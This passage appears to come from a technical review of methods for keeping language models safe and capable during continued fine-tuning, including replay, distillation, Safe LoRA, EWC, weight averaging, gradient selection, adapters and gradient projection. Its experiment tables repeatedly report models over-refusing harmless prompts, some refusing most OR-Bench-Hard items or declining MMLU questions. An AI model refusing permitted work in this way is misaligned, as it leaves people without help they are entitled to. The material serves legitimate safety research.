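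The interaction for over-refusal is more informative, because the XSTest rates are far from both 0% and 100%. When Ruellan and Benavides-Prado added distillation to task training, Mistral's over-refusal rate on XSTest rose from 2.8% to 7.9%. When they added it to supervised replay, the rate fell from 28.0% to 17.3%. Distillation pulls the model back toward its starting behavior, so it increases refusals when task training has weakened them and reduces them when supervised replay has made them too common.

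How well the combination works depends on the starting model. Adding distillation to supervised replay cut Llama's over-refusal on XSTest from 24.9% to 10.5%, while ASR rose by only 0.2 points, or half a prompt out of 240. Llama rarely answered harmful requests to begin with, so staying close to its old behavior made it only slightly less safe. For Mistral, the same change raised ASR from 1.0% to 7.1%, and over-refusal on OR-Bench-Hard stayed above 60%.

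A smaller test on Gemma-2-9B-IT, a Google chat model, gave a similar pattern in a single task order:

| Training | ASR | Over-refusal, XSTest | Over-refusal, OR-Bench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 2.1% | 16.0% | 79.0% |
| Tasks only | 15.4% | 18.0% | 60.6% |
| Supervised replay | 1.2% | 26.8% | 91.6% |
| Output distillation | 2.1% | 17.2% | 82.4% |
| Both | 2.5% | 16.8% | 78.6% |

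The starting model answered only five of the 240 harmful requests, so replay had little room to improve its safety. With supervised replay it answered three, while over-refusal rose by more than 10 points on both tests. All three models have 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the results may not hold for much larger models or for models that reason at length before answering.

Combining replay with a penalty on changed outputs is simpler when the only goal is to protect capability. In *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Riemer, Miehling and colleagues (2025) trained LoRA adapters for four Qwen 2.5 chat models on small datasets for tasks such as text simplification and headline writing. They replayed public web text with next-token loss and applied a KL penalty to the new task's examples, whereas Ruellan and Benavides-Prado applied distillation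 to the replayed examples. The table shows the average drop on six general tests, with the average gain on the new tasks in brackets.

| | No KL penalty | KL weight 0.001 | KL weight 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No replay | 15.4 (2.5) | 8.4 (2.7) | 1.2 (1.8) |
| One replayed example per task example | 5.4 (2.4) | 2.8 (2.6) | −0.1 (1.5) |

With the smaller KL weight, combining replay with the KL penalty led to less forgetting than either measure alone and did not reduce performance on the new tasks. With the larger weight, the models did not forget, but they learned less. The two measures work together here because web text and the old model's outputs both help to preserve general ability. In safety replay, they conflict wherever the old model's behavior differs from the supplied answers. Riemer and colleagues did not test refusals.

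### More harmless examples in the buffer

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado also tried a buffer with 250 harmful and 250 harmless prompts in place of the 350 and 150. They tested it only on Mistral, with supervised replay and distillation combined, in two task orders:

| Measure | Order ending in code, 70:30 | Order ending in code, 50:50 | Order ending in science, 70:30 | Order ending in science, 50:50 |
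|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASR | 8.3% | 13.8% | 6.7% | 7.9% |
| Over-refusal, XSTest | 17.6% | 16.0% | 17.6% | 16.8% |
| Over-refusal, OR-Bench-Hard | 58.8% | 48.0% | 64.6% | 50.0% |

The balanced buffer reduced over-refusal on OR-Bench-Hard by 11 to 15 points and raised the attack success rate by 1 to 6 points. Results on XSTest changed by two to four prompts, which could easily be noise. The model trained with this buffer still refused about half of the OR-Bench-Hard prompts, compared with 13% before training.

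The buffer always held 500 examples, so adding harmless prompts meant removing harmful ones, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. It also can't show whether a smaller buffer would have kept most of the safety with less over-refusal. Other studies of safety replay suggest it might, since Pham and colleagues got most of the reduction in attack success rate from their first 250 examples. The loss weights may also matter. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tried only 0 and 1, although Buzzega and colleagues found that image classifiers were not very sensitive to the weights.

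### Task scores and task order

The choice of replay method barely affected scores on the three tasks. Mistral's average score for code completion, which measures how closely its code matches the correct code, rose from 9.8 before training to between 53.2 and 54.1, depending on the method. Forgetting of earlier tasks was also slight, averaging at most 1.2 points with replay and 2.3 without it. Refusal rates varied much more, with one version of Mistral refusing 66% of the OR-Bench-Hard prompts and another refusing 4%.

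The order of the tasks had a large effect on safety when there was no replay. Averaging the two orders that end with each task gives these attack success rates:

| Last task | Mistral | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Science questions | 75.4% | 47.7% |
| German summarization | 68.2% | 30.9% |
| Code | 62.5% | 22.1% |

When Llama learned science questions first, its ASR rose only to 10.4%. The damage was much greater when they came after the other two tasks, so testing each task separately would have underestimated the risk. Training on a single type of task also reduced safety. Three successive batches of code, with 5,000 examples in total, raised ASR by 17.5 points for Mistral and 22.9 for Llama.

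Replay removed most of the dependence on order. With both signals, final ASR over all six orders ranged from 6.2% to 8.8% for Mistral and from 0.8% to 2.1% for Llama. Without replay, the ranges were 57.9–76.2% for Mistral and 19.6–52.1% for Llama.

### Correcting the weights instead of replaying data

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado also tested *Safe LoRA* (Hsu, Lin and colleagues, 2024), which needs no replay data. For each weight matrix, Hsu, Lin and colleagues compute the difference, V, between a chat model's weights and those of the pretrained model it came from. They treat V as a record of what alignment training changed, and suspect that LoRA updates reduce safety when they depart from the directions in V.

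After task training, Safe LoRA calculates an adjusted version of each LoRA update ΔW:

adjusted update = (V Vᵀ / ‖V‖) ΔW

Here ‖V‖ is the overall size of V. The multiplication emphasizes the part of the update that lies along the main directions in V. Safe LoRA replaces the original update with the adjusted one only when the cosine similarity between them is below a threshold τ. Hsu and colleagues found that Llama-2-7B-Chat needed adjustments in about 11% of its layers and Llama-3-8B-Instruct in up to 35%.

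Ruellan and Benavides-Prado found that Safe LoRA with τ set to 0.5 lowered Llama's attack success rate from 38.3% to 20.3% but raised its over-refusal rate on OR-Bench-Hard from 11.1% to 43.7%. Both changes moved the model back toward its starting behavior. This is plausible because V contains everything that chat training changed, including whatever made Llama refuse harmless prompts.

The same threshold did not help Mistral, whose ASR was 72.4% with Safe LoRA and 69.6% without it. In a separate test on one task order, raising τ from 0.5 to 1.0 lowered ASR from 77.5% to 50.4%, close to the starting model's 52.1%. At τ = 1.0, Safe LoRA adjusts essentially every update, and it may have undone much of the task training. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado did not measure task scores after the adjustment or tune the threshold for each model, so these results do not show whether a well-tuned version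 could compete with replay.

### Why an unchanged refusal direction does not mean a safe model

Researchers have found that a model's internal activations differ in a fairly consistent direction between harmful and harmless prompts, and that this direction is related to refusal. If preserving it also preserved safety, developers could monitor it during training instead of testing the model's answers. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado measured how closely the direction after training matched the original, with 1 meaning no change:

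| Training | Mistral similarity | Mistral ASR | Llama similarity | Llama ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks only | 0.737 | 69.6% | 0.891 | 38.3% |
| Supervised replay | 0.718 | 1.0% | 0.827 | 1.2% |
| Output distillation | 0.976 | 46.7% | 0.995 | 4.9% |
| Both | 0.960 | 7.1% | 0.992 | 1.4% |

Supervised replay changed the direction the most and led to the lowest attack success rate (ASR) in both models. In Mistral, task training alone changed the direction almost as much but led to the highest ASR. Distillation left Mistral's direction nearly intact both with and without supervised replay, but ASR was 46.7% in one case and 7.1% in the other.

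Further tests suggested that Llama's refusals depended much less on this direction after supervised replay than before. The model may have come to rely on other directions or layers, but Ruellan and Benavides-Prado could not determine this because they examined only one layer per model. A developer who monitored only the direction in Mistral would have seen almost no difference between task training alone and supervised replay, although attack success rates under the two methods differed by nearly 69 points.

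## How does regularization limit forgetting without old data?

Replay requires old examples, or close substitutes, throughout the new training. Regularization instead penalizes change, so the developer only has to keep the old weights or a working copy of the old model. The penalty protects different things depending on where it measures the change.

### Elastic weight consolidation

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) charges more for changing the weights that matter most to the old task. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, minimize

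loss = new-task loss + Σᵢ (λ/2) Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here θᵢ* is the value of weight i after the old training, and λ sets the overall strength of the penalty. Fᵢ is the weight's Fisher information, the average squared slope of the log probability of the model's outputs with respect to that weight. EWC needs old-task inputs, or a substitute, only once to calculate Fᵢ, and the developer can then discard them.

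Suppose a model with two weights is good at arithmetic, and training on refusals changes the weights by δ₁ and δ₂. Arithmetic depends mainly on the first weight, with F₁ = 1 and F₂ = 0.125, so its loss rises by ½(δ₁² + 0.125δ₂²). The refusal loss is ½(δ₁ + δ₂ − 2)², which means that any two changes adding up to 2 teach the refusals perfectly. With λ = 1, EWC minimizes

½(δ₁ + δ₂ − 2)² + ½(δ₁² + 0.125δ₂²)

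At the minimum, δ₁ = 0.125δ₂ = 2 − δ₁ − δ₂, so δ₁ = 0.2 and δ₂ = 1.6. The table compares this solution with those for no penalty and for an equal penalty on both weights, set so that the model learns the refusals as well as it does here.

| Penalty | δ₁ | δ₂ | Refusal loss | Rise in arithmetic loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.56 |
| Equal on both weights | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.02 | 0.46 |
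| EWC | 0.2 | 1.6 | 0.02 | 0.18 |

EWC does less damage because it puts most of the change into the weight that arithmetic hardly uses.

The formula assumes that the old loss is shaped like a bowl around the old weights and that each weight affects it independently. If the arithmetic loss also contained a term 0.3δ₁δ₂, the same solution would raise that loss by 0.28 instead of 0.18, but the penalty would stay the same.

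Kirkpatrick and colleagues trained small networks to classify handwritten digits, scrambling the pixels differently for each task. The network could not learn the second task properly with an equal penalty on every weight, but with EWC it learned the second task and retained the first. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) repeated this kind of experiment in a paper with the same title as Kirkpatrick's. They also found that the network forgot much less with EWC, though it learned new tasks slightly more slowly.

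On a sequence of ten Atari games, EWC did worse than ten separate networks. To find out why, Kirkpatrick and colleagues added noise to the weights only in directions that the Fisher information rated as having no effect. The game score should have stayed the same, but it fell, so some weights that EWC treated as unimportant did affect performance.

The importance of a weight can also change during training. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) found that harmless fine-tuning made safety more sensitive to changes in some late layers. Measuring importance before fine-tuning could therefore miss weights that matter later.

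### Learning without forgetting

Li and Hoiem (2016), in *Learning without Forgetting*, penalize changes in an image classifier's outputs instead of its weights. Before training, they run the old network on the new task's images and record its probabilities for the old labels. They then minimize

loss = new-task loss − λ Σᵢ qᵢ log pᵢ

where qᵢ is the recorded probability of old label i and pᵢ is the current one. Both are first raised to the power 1/T and rescaled to add up to 1. With T = 2, the value Li and Hoiem used, probabilities of 90% and 10% become 75% and 25%, so the less likely labels count for more.

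A network that recognizes scenes will assign scene probabilities even to a close-up of a bird, and the penalty keeps those probabilities stable. The method assumes that doing so also preserves the network's responses to actual scenes. The fall in old-task accuracy, in percentage points, shows how far this held:

| Old task, then new task | Fine-tuning alone | Learning without forgetting | Training on old and new images |
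|---|---|---|---|
| Objects, then similar objects | 1.7 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Scenes, then bird species | 8.4 | 3.8 | 1.5 |
| Objects, then handwritten digits | 10.1 | 7.3 | 0.1 |

The penalty prevented about half the loss in the first two cases but only about a quarter with handwritten digits, which Li and Hoiem had expected to be poor substitutes for photographs. It still worked better than an equal penalty on changes in the weights.

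### The KL penalty in preference training

Preference training usually penalizes movement away from a reference model, normally the starting model, as InstructGPT's training did. Without replay, reinforcement learning maximizes

average of [reward − η log(p_new / p_ref)]

over responses that the new model writes. The average of the log ratio is the KL divergence of the new model from the reference. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, give the ideal solution for each possible response:

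p_new = p_ref × exp(reward / η) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the reference model refuses a harmful request 20% of the time, and the reward is 1 for refusing and 0 for answering. The ideal refusal rate is then 40% with η = 1, 65% with η = 0.5 and over 99.9% with η = 0.1.

DPO rearranges this solution to express the reward through the two models' probabilities. For each pair of responses, its loss is

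−log σ(η [log(p_new / p_ref) for the preferred response − log(p_new / p_ref) for the rejected response])

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. There is no separate penalty. DPO compares the new model with the reference only on the responses in the preference dataset.

The KL penalty in reinforcement learning can also stay small when the model loses a behavior, because it averages over the new model's responses. Suppose the reference model answers a borderline prompt half the time. A new model that always refuses has a penalty of only η × log 2, or about 0.69η. If the average were over the reference model's responses, as in the replay penalty that Marek and colleagues used, the penalty would grow without limit as the new model's chance of answering approached zero.

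### What a penalty on new-task prompts can miss

A developer with no old data can only measure changes in outputs on the new task's prompts. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, show why keeping those changes small may not protect safety. They assume that the starting model responds to safety prompts exactly as intended, so the loss of safety equals the average KL divergence between the old and new models on those prompts. The divergence on the new task's prompts, such as coding prompts, does not appear in this result, so it can be small while safety falls.

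A linear model that represents a coding prompt as (1, 0) and a harmful prompt as (0.6, 0.8) illustrates the problem. If the new task requires the coding prompt's score to rise by 1, ordinary training changes the weights by (1, 0), which also raises the harmful prompt's score by 0.6. A penalty on the coding prompt's score can reduce that side effect only by making the model learn less of the new task.

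Changing the two weights by (1, −0.75) would teach the task fully without changing the harmful prompt's score. But training on the coding prompt never changes the second weight, with or without the penalty, because that weight doesn't affect the model's output on that prompt. Replaying the harmful prompt would change the second weight.

Riemer and colleagues found that penalties on new-task prompts can still protect general ability. This is partly because the penalties restrain learning as a whole. They are least reliable for behavior that the new prompts rarely involve, such as refusing when the task data is harmless.

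Springer and colleagues also argue that safety can fall suddenly after a stable start. The first training steps may avoid the directions that matter for refusal, but the curvature of the new task's loss can turn later steps toward them. Under the paper's assumptions, movement in those directions grows at least as fast as the square of training time, and the decline in safety grows with the fourth power, so doubling the training time could multiply the decline by 16. The result applies only early in training, but it is a good reason to test safety throughout a run.

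### Averaging the old and new weights

Weight averaging is a correction after ordinary training:

averaged weights = (1 − α) × old weights + α × new weights

In the two-weight example, moving only halfway from the starting weights to the solution without a penalty raises the arithmetic loss by 0.14 instead of 0.56 and lowers the refusal loss from 2 to 0.5. The rise in arithmetic loss and the remaining refusal loss are each a quarter of their largest value, because each loss grows with the square of the distance from its minimum. The method works only if no region of high loss lies between the two sets of weights.

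In that example, averaging with α = 0.9 gives the same weights as the equal penalty, so it has no advantage over penalizing the weights directly. Lin and colleagues found that averaging did have an advantage in a real language model. They trained the 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA on preferences for helpful and harmless answers, repeatedly sampling several responses and fine-tuning on the one with the highest reward. As reward rose, the model got worse at translation and reading comprehension.

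Averaging the models from before and after this training gave a better Pareto front of reward and general ability than nearly all the alternatives, which included early stopping, LoRA, output distillation and weight penalties. Averaging also beat replay on two of three kinds of test.

Lin and colleagues suggest that the two models rely partly on different features, which are less likely to fail together. They expected the greatest benefit from averaging the early layers, where different tasks share basic features such as word representations. Averaging only the first 8 of the 26 layers improved both reward and general ability. They then chose a separate α for each third of the network while keeping the average α fixed.

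On Zephyr-7B-β, a chat model trained with DPO, averaging the old and new models' weights raised the GPT-4-judged win rate from 8.1% to 9.3% and reading comprehension from 37.5 to 38.9. Lin and colleagues recommend an average α of 0.2, which by their formula gives the old model 80% of the weight. They measured alignment by reward and win rate, not by attack success or over-refusal, so the results don't show how well averaging preserves refusals.

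Later work also supports averaging for general ability:

- *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) averaged pretrained and instruction-tuned models. This restored calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy, while accuracy stayed the same or improved.
- *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that averaged models often beat both of the original models on overall preference scores.
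- *Wolof-Adapted Industry-Ready Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) describes a search over averaging weights for a model adapted to Wolof, a West African language. The best mixture after supervised fine-tuning was 40% base model and 60% adapted model. After DPO it was equal parts of the base, fine-tuned and DPO models.

The effect of weight averaging on safety should depend on which model supplies the old weights. Averaging after safety fine-tuning moves the model back toward one that answered more harmful requests. If the model is instead averaged after later task training, it moves back toward how it refused requests before that training, including its refusals of harmless prompts.

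### Constraining the safety loss or the weights

*Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways to protect safety when an aligned model is later fine-tuned on a task. The first is safety replay, which adds λ times the loss on a safety dataset to the task loss. This dataset is usually a substitute for the original safety data, which is unpublished. The second keeps the weights within a distance ε of the aligned model and needs no safety data.

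They define the safety gap as the difference between the model's loss on the original safety data and the lowest possible loss. The capability gap is the same quantity for the new task. Their upper bounds are:

| | Constraint on safety loss | Constraint on weights |
|---|---|---|
| Safety gap | A term proportional to 1/λ, plus terms for mismatch between the substitute and original data | Starting gap + L × ε |
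| Capability gap | λ × sum over shared prompts of (share of safety data × KL divergence between safety and task answers) | Starting gap − G² / (2L′) |

L is the greatest rate at which the safety loss can change near the aligned weights. G is the length of the task loss's gradient at those weights, and L′ is an upper bound on how quickly that gradient can change.

If 10% of the safety prompts also appear in the task data, the divergence between the two sets of answers is 2, and λ is 0.5, then the capability gap is at most 0.5 × 0.1 × 2 = 0.1. If the datasets share no prompts, the bound is zero for any λ.

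That zero depends on the strong assumption that one setting of the weights gives the ideal answers to all the task and safety prompts, and that training finds the best solution. This assumption rules out the interference between different prompts that makes forgetting a problem. The bound also treats two prompts that differ by one word as entirely separate, so it cannot account for refusals that spread to similar prompts.

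The safety bound for the first method also requires that the probability the model gives any answer stay above some minimum. The proof needs this lower limit on log probability, but the assumption as printed states only an upper limit, which every model satisfies. The lower limit can be very loose for long text. If a model gives each token of a 100-token answer a probability of 50%, the negative log probability of the whole answer is about 69.

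The bounds for the second method assume that both losses change smoothly within the allowed distance. The capability bound also requires ε to be at least G/L′, a condition missing from the theorem. Without it, the bound implies an improvement even when ε is zero and the weights cannot move. All four results are upper limits on the gaps, so they do not prove that a tradeoff is unavoidable.

Chen and colleagues' experiments support the general pattern but did not test refusals. They trained Llama-2-7B on Orca, a general instruction dataset, and treated the loss on Orca as the safety loss. A substitute dataset with answers from GPT-4, which also wrote Orca's answers, kept that loss lower than the same prompts with answers from an older model. The capability gap was smaller when the model learned to edit code than when it learned Alpaca, whose prompts resemble Orca's. Constraining the weights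 could keep the safety loss low, but the model learned less of the new task.

Safe LoRA is a more direct test of constraining weights. It adjusts updates that depart from the directions in which chat training moved the weights. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) found that Safe LoRA made two Llama models safer on all four training datasets but consistently lowered their task accuracy. With Safe LoRA, a Qwen model trained on science questions became less safe and less accurate.

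A limit on how far the weights can move ignores the direction of the change, which also affects safety. *AsFT*, which introduces another data-free constraint, reports that moving the weights along the difference between an aligned and an unaligned model preserved safety, while moving them perpendicular to it quickly damaged safety.

### Leaving out high-gradient examples

Instead of adding a penalty, a developer can leave out the training examples that do the most damage. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, do this without any safety data. For each batch of task examples, they:

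1. Calculate every example's loss and drop those more than one standard deviation from the average, which leaves about 68%.
2. Calculate the length of the gradient that each remaining example produces.
3. Train on the examples closest to the median length, choosing enough to make up 20% of the original batch.

Two chat models were first fine-tuned on 3,000 of the 15,000 ordinary instructions in the Dolly dataset, selected in one of three ways. Qwen2.5-7B's attack success rate rose from 2.1% to 18.4% with the highest-gradient examples, to 12.7% with random examples and to 5.8% with examples whose gradients were near the median. The ranking was the same for Llama-3.1-8B.

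The main experiment trained LoRA adapters on Dolly, school mathematics, medical questions and reading comprehension in turn. The table shows attack success rates on 520 harmful requests from AdvBench, as judged by the safety classifier Llama Guard 3 and averaged over the four stages and three random seeds.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 36.7% | 44.2% | 16.6% |
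| Random examples | 31.1% | 31.9% | 11.8% |
| KL penalty | 33.5% | 43.6% | 17.8% |
| EWC | 17.4% | 40.2% | 14.1% |
| Median-gradient examples | 10.2% | 18.3% | 6.0% |

Compared with standard fine-tuning, selection raised the average task score by about 2 points for Qwen2.5 and 4 for Qwen3, and hardly changed it for Llama.

The KL penalty barely helped, as one would expect, since it was applied without safety prompts. EWC helped Qwen2.5 much more than Llama. On HarmBench, Llama's attack success rate was 31.0% with EWC, 27.8% with standard fine-tuning and 5.0% with selection. If the Fisher information came from the task data, EWC would have protected the weights that matter for those tasks, which may not be the ones that matter for refusal.

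Results varied a lot between stages and seeds, with standard deviations of 5 to 17 points for the selection method. Task order also mattered. In two other orders, the attack success rate against Llama was about 1% with selection, compared with 8% and 16% with random examples.

The high-gradient examples mostly had short answers. In a sample of 10,000 Dolly examples, answers averaged 11.5 tokens in the high-gradient group, 55 in the middle group and 202 in the low-gradient group. A chat model that normally writes long answers assigns low probability to short ones, so they produce large gradients. Shi and colleagues likewise found that training on short factual answers caused severe forgetting.

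Selection may therefore work partly as a filter on answer length. A direct length filter would be a useful comparison because it would avoid calculating the gradients, which makes training take about 50% longer. Choosing the lowest-gradient examples made all three models even safer but lowered task scores by 0.8 to 1.9 points.

Limiting the size of the gradients was much less effective. The best setting lowered Qwen2.5's attack success rate only from 36.7% to 31.2%. Bach and colleagues conclude that the content of the examples matters more than the size of the updates. But this test is not decisive, because their optimizer, AdamW, already rescales each update.

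Filtering cannot prevent every loss of safety. *When Safety Routing Breaks* found that outlying examples whose gradients conflict with safety are enough to damage it, but similar damage can occur without them. Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, attribute much of the damage to poor choices of learning rate, batch size and number of steps. Bach and colleagues used only one learning rate in their main experiment, and a lower one might have reduced the advantage of selection.

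Bach and colleagues trained on Dolly first to reduce excessive refusals, but they did not measure over-refusal. Limiting drift could also preserve excessive refusals, as output distillation did in Llama.

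## How do parameter isolation and gradient projection protect capability?

Parameter isolation and gradient projection limit how training can change a model, whereas a penalty only discourages damaging changes, and a strong enough training signal can outweigh it. Isolation restricts which weights can change, or how many independent directions the change can have. Projection removes the part of each training step that would affect chosen abilities.

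### Low-rank adapters as isolation

Freezing the original weights doesn't protect capability while a LoRA adapter is on, so any protection has to come from the adapter's low rank. A rank-1 adapter changes a layer's output by

change in output = b (a · x)

where x is the layer's input and a and b are trained vectors. The adapter has no effect when x is perpendicular to a. If a responds mainly to harmful requests and b pushes the model toward refusal, arithmetic should come through almost unchanged.

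Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, tested whether such a narrow update is enough. They fine-tuned three reasoning models, with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters, on harmful requests paired with refusals, with no general data. One version trained all the weights for five passes through the data. The other trained rank-1 adapters in the MLP layers, which process each token separately, for ten passes.

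Full training made the models much safer but worse at competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions and coding. The adapters made the models about as safe as full training did, and their reasoning scores stayed close to the original models'. Some scores fell slightly, such as the 14-billion-parameter model's coding score, but the 7-billion-parameter model's scores rose slightly.

Rank-1 adapters gave the best tradeoff on mathematics and close to the best on science. In the largest model, adapters in 16 middle layers worked nearly as well as adapters in all 48 layers, and better than adapters in 16 early or late layers. The safety tests used undisguised harmful requests, so these results don't show how well the refusals withstand jailbreaks. None of the tests measured over-refusal.

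### Why unused rank could do damage

Xue and Mirzasoleiman explain the result with a linear model that learns an old task and then a new one. The new task's inputs contain a little noise along the directions that the old task uses. The old weights turn this noise into errors, so training on the new task alone favors erasing those weights, and full training erases all of them.

A low-rank adapter first spends its rank on learning the new task, because that reduces the loss most. Any rank left over goes to erasing old weights. If the new task needs rank r_new and the adapter has rank r, then, apart from terms that vanish as the noise becomes small,

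old-task loss ≤ C × (r − r_new) / D

C is the loss of a model that always predicts zero. D is the old task's stable rank, the sum of its squared singular values divided by the largest squared value, which roughly counts the directions the task relies on. One unneeded rank in the adapter can add up to 1% of C to the old task's loss when D = 100, and up to 83% when D = 1.2. The adapter still needs enough rank to learn the new task.

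By this account, adapters work well when the new behavior is simple and the old ability is complex, which is plausibly true of refusal and reasoning. But Xue and Mirzasoleiman did not measure the dimension of either. They found that LoRA gave a poor tradeoff on Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a chat model without extended reasoning, and suggest this is because instruction following has a lower dimension than reasoning. The model is also about a fifth the size of their smallest reasoning model, which could explain the poor tradeoff just as well.

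### Adapters in larger chat models

Results from larger chat models suggest that size matters. In *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained three such models on 4,000 jailbreak prompts with safe responses. They compared adapter training with two kinds of full training, one on the same data and one on a mixture that also contained 12,000 general instructions.

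| Model | Training | ASR, WildJailbreak | MMLU | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 40.1% | 70.4 | 71.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Full, safety data only | 0.1% | 67.2 | 60.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Full, with general data | 16.3% | 68.8 | 61.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | LoRA, safety data only | 7.8% | 69.5 | 70.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 18.3% | 54.5 | 45.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Full, safety data only | 0.1% | 9.3 | 32.6 |
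| Llama-3.1-8B | Full, with general data | 15.3% | 63.4 | 42.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | LoRA, safety data only | 0.5% | 53.5 | 45.6 |
| Mistral-7B | None | 56.7% | 56.8 | 10.0 |
| Mistral-7B | Full, safety data only | 0.0% | 6.3 | 0.4 |
| Mistral-7B | Full, with general data | 29.4% | 55.5 | 14.4 |
| Mistral-7B | LoRA, safety data only | 7.2% | 53.4 | 12.6 |

MMLU questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25. Scores of 9.3 and 6.3 suggest that the models were declining to answer, not that they had forgotten the facts. Mou and colleagues read some responses and found that the models often refused harmless instructions. Much of what the adapters prevented may therefore have been over-refusal.

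The adapters lowered attack success more than the mixture did in all three models and preserved more of Qwen's and Llama's mathematical ability. The comparison isn't entirely fair to full training, which reduced attack success almost to zero on safety data alone. Stopping full training earlier might have given a tradeoff closer to LoRA's. With DPO, adapters preserved capability but improved safety much less, leaving attack success at 29.4% for Qwen and 40.0% for Mistral.

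Mou and colleagues used rank 8 by default and found that very high ranks weakened the safety gain, while very low ranks reduced capability slightly more. This is the opposite of the prediction that unused rank damages old abilities, although the effects were small.

### Does safety have its own subspace?

Mou and colleagues argue that adapters work because they put safety in a subspace nearly perpendicular to the one the model already uses. For each weight matrix, they compared the eight main input directions of the update with those of the original weights. The largest inner product was usually below 0.1 for LoRA and above 0.4 for full training.

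LoRA's overlap of less than 0.1 is close to what random directions would give. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for the expected overlap of random subspaces. For two sets of eight directions in a 4,096-dimensional space, the size of most layer inputs in Llama-3.1-8B, the formula implies a typical inner product of about 0.016. The largest of the 64 inner products would be around 0.04, and the largest across all the model's matrices around 0.06. An update can also avoid the eight main directions and still disturb some of the thousands of others.

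The model's activations are better evidence that the adapters act selectively. In most layers, Mou and colleagues' adapters changed the weights more than full training did, but they changed the activations less on harmless prompts and more on jailbreaks.

Ponkshe and colleagues looked for directions specific to safety in five Llama and Qwen models and found none. They identified the directions in which alignment had changed the weights most, then fine-tuned the models on either mathematics or harmful answers. Keeping only the part of the fine-tuning update along those directions preserved more of the mathematical gain than keeping an equally large random part, but it also preserved more of the harm. When they trained on a mixture of the two, removing those directions reduced both harm and mathematical ability.

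In these experiments, later task training erodes safety, which is the reverse of the case Mou and colleagues studied. The results still give reason to doubt that a developer can find one fixed set of safety directions and protect it, as Safe LoRA tries to do.

### Switching the adapter on only when needed

Low rank doesn't always protect capability. *CLEAR* (2026) reports that always-on adapters in Llama-3-8B-Instruct left its GSM8K score about 7 points below the 73.5% achieved with a gated adapter. The gate is a small network that reads the model's activations on the prompt and outputs a number g between 0 and 1. Each adapted layer then computes

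output = (W + g ΔW) x

where W holds the frozen weights and ΔW is the adapter's update. At g = 0 the model behaves exactly as it did before safety training.

The adapter trains only on harmful prompts, while the gate learns to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones, including harmless prompts written like jailbreaks. The gated adapter cut attack success on HarmBench from 32.3% to 0.5%. However, the gate still has to tell these prompts apart, which is what makes refusal difficult. The model responds much as it did before safety training if the gate gives a harmful prompt a low score, and it may refuse a borderline prompt that gets a high one.

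### Projecting the safety gradient

Gradient projection identifies the directions in weight space that matter for chosen old abilities at the current weights, and removes any component along them from each safety update. It does not require safety to have a subspace of its own.

Let g be the gradient of the safety loss and r the gradient of a reference loss, such as the loss on arithmetic. To first order, a step perpendicular to r leaves the reference loss unchanged. With u = r / |r|, the projected gradient is

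g̃ = g − (g · u) u

The training step is −η g̃. No other direction that leaves the reference loss unchanged to first order reduces the safety loss faster. To prove this, split g into g∥, which lies along r, and g⊥, which is perpendicular to it. An allowed direction v has length 1 and is perpendicular to r, so

g · v = g∥ · v + g⊥ · v = g⊥ · v

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, g⊥ · v can't be lower than −|g⊥|. It reaches that value only when v points directly against g⊥, and g⊥ is exactly the projected gradient g̃. (If g⊥ is zero, no allowed direction reduces the safety loss to first order.)

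Suppose the safety gradient is (3, 4) and the reference gradient is (1, 0), so the projected gradient is (0, 4). An ordinary step of size η would reduce the safety loss by about η(3² + 4²) = 25η, and the projected step by about 16η, so projection keeps 64% of the first-order gain. In general, it keeps a fraction 1 − s², where s is the cosine similarity of the two gradients, here 0.6.

In this example, the ordinary step would also have reduced the reference loss, by 3η. Projection gives up that benefit because it prevents the reference loss from falling as well as rising. If the reference gradient were (−1, 0), the projected step would be the same, but the ordinary step would have raised the reference loss by 3η. A developer could keep the accidental improvement in the original example by projecting only when the ordinary step would raise the reference loss.

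### Estimating the directions to protect

Sun and colleagues apply this rule in OGPSA, short for Orthogonal Gradient Projection for Safety Alignment, which came out ahead of replay and LoRA on their combined score. They use 200 examples of general instructions and 200 factual questions with correct answers. Training then works as follows:

1. At regular intervals, compute the average gradient on a small batch from each reference set, using the current weights.
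2. Turn these gradients into perpendicular unit vectors with the Gram–Schmidt process, which subtracts from each gradient its overlap with the earlier ones. Drop any that nearly duplicate another.
3. For each batch of safety data, compute the safety gradient and subtract its component along every unit vector.
4. Update the weights with what remains.

For example, Gram–Schmidt turns the reference gradients (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0) into (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). The proof above also holds for several references, with g⊥ perpendicular to all of them.

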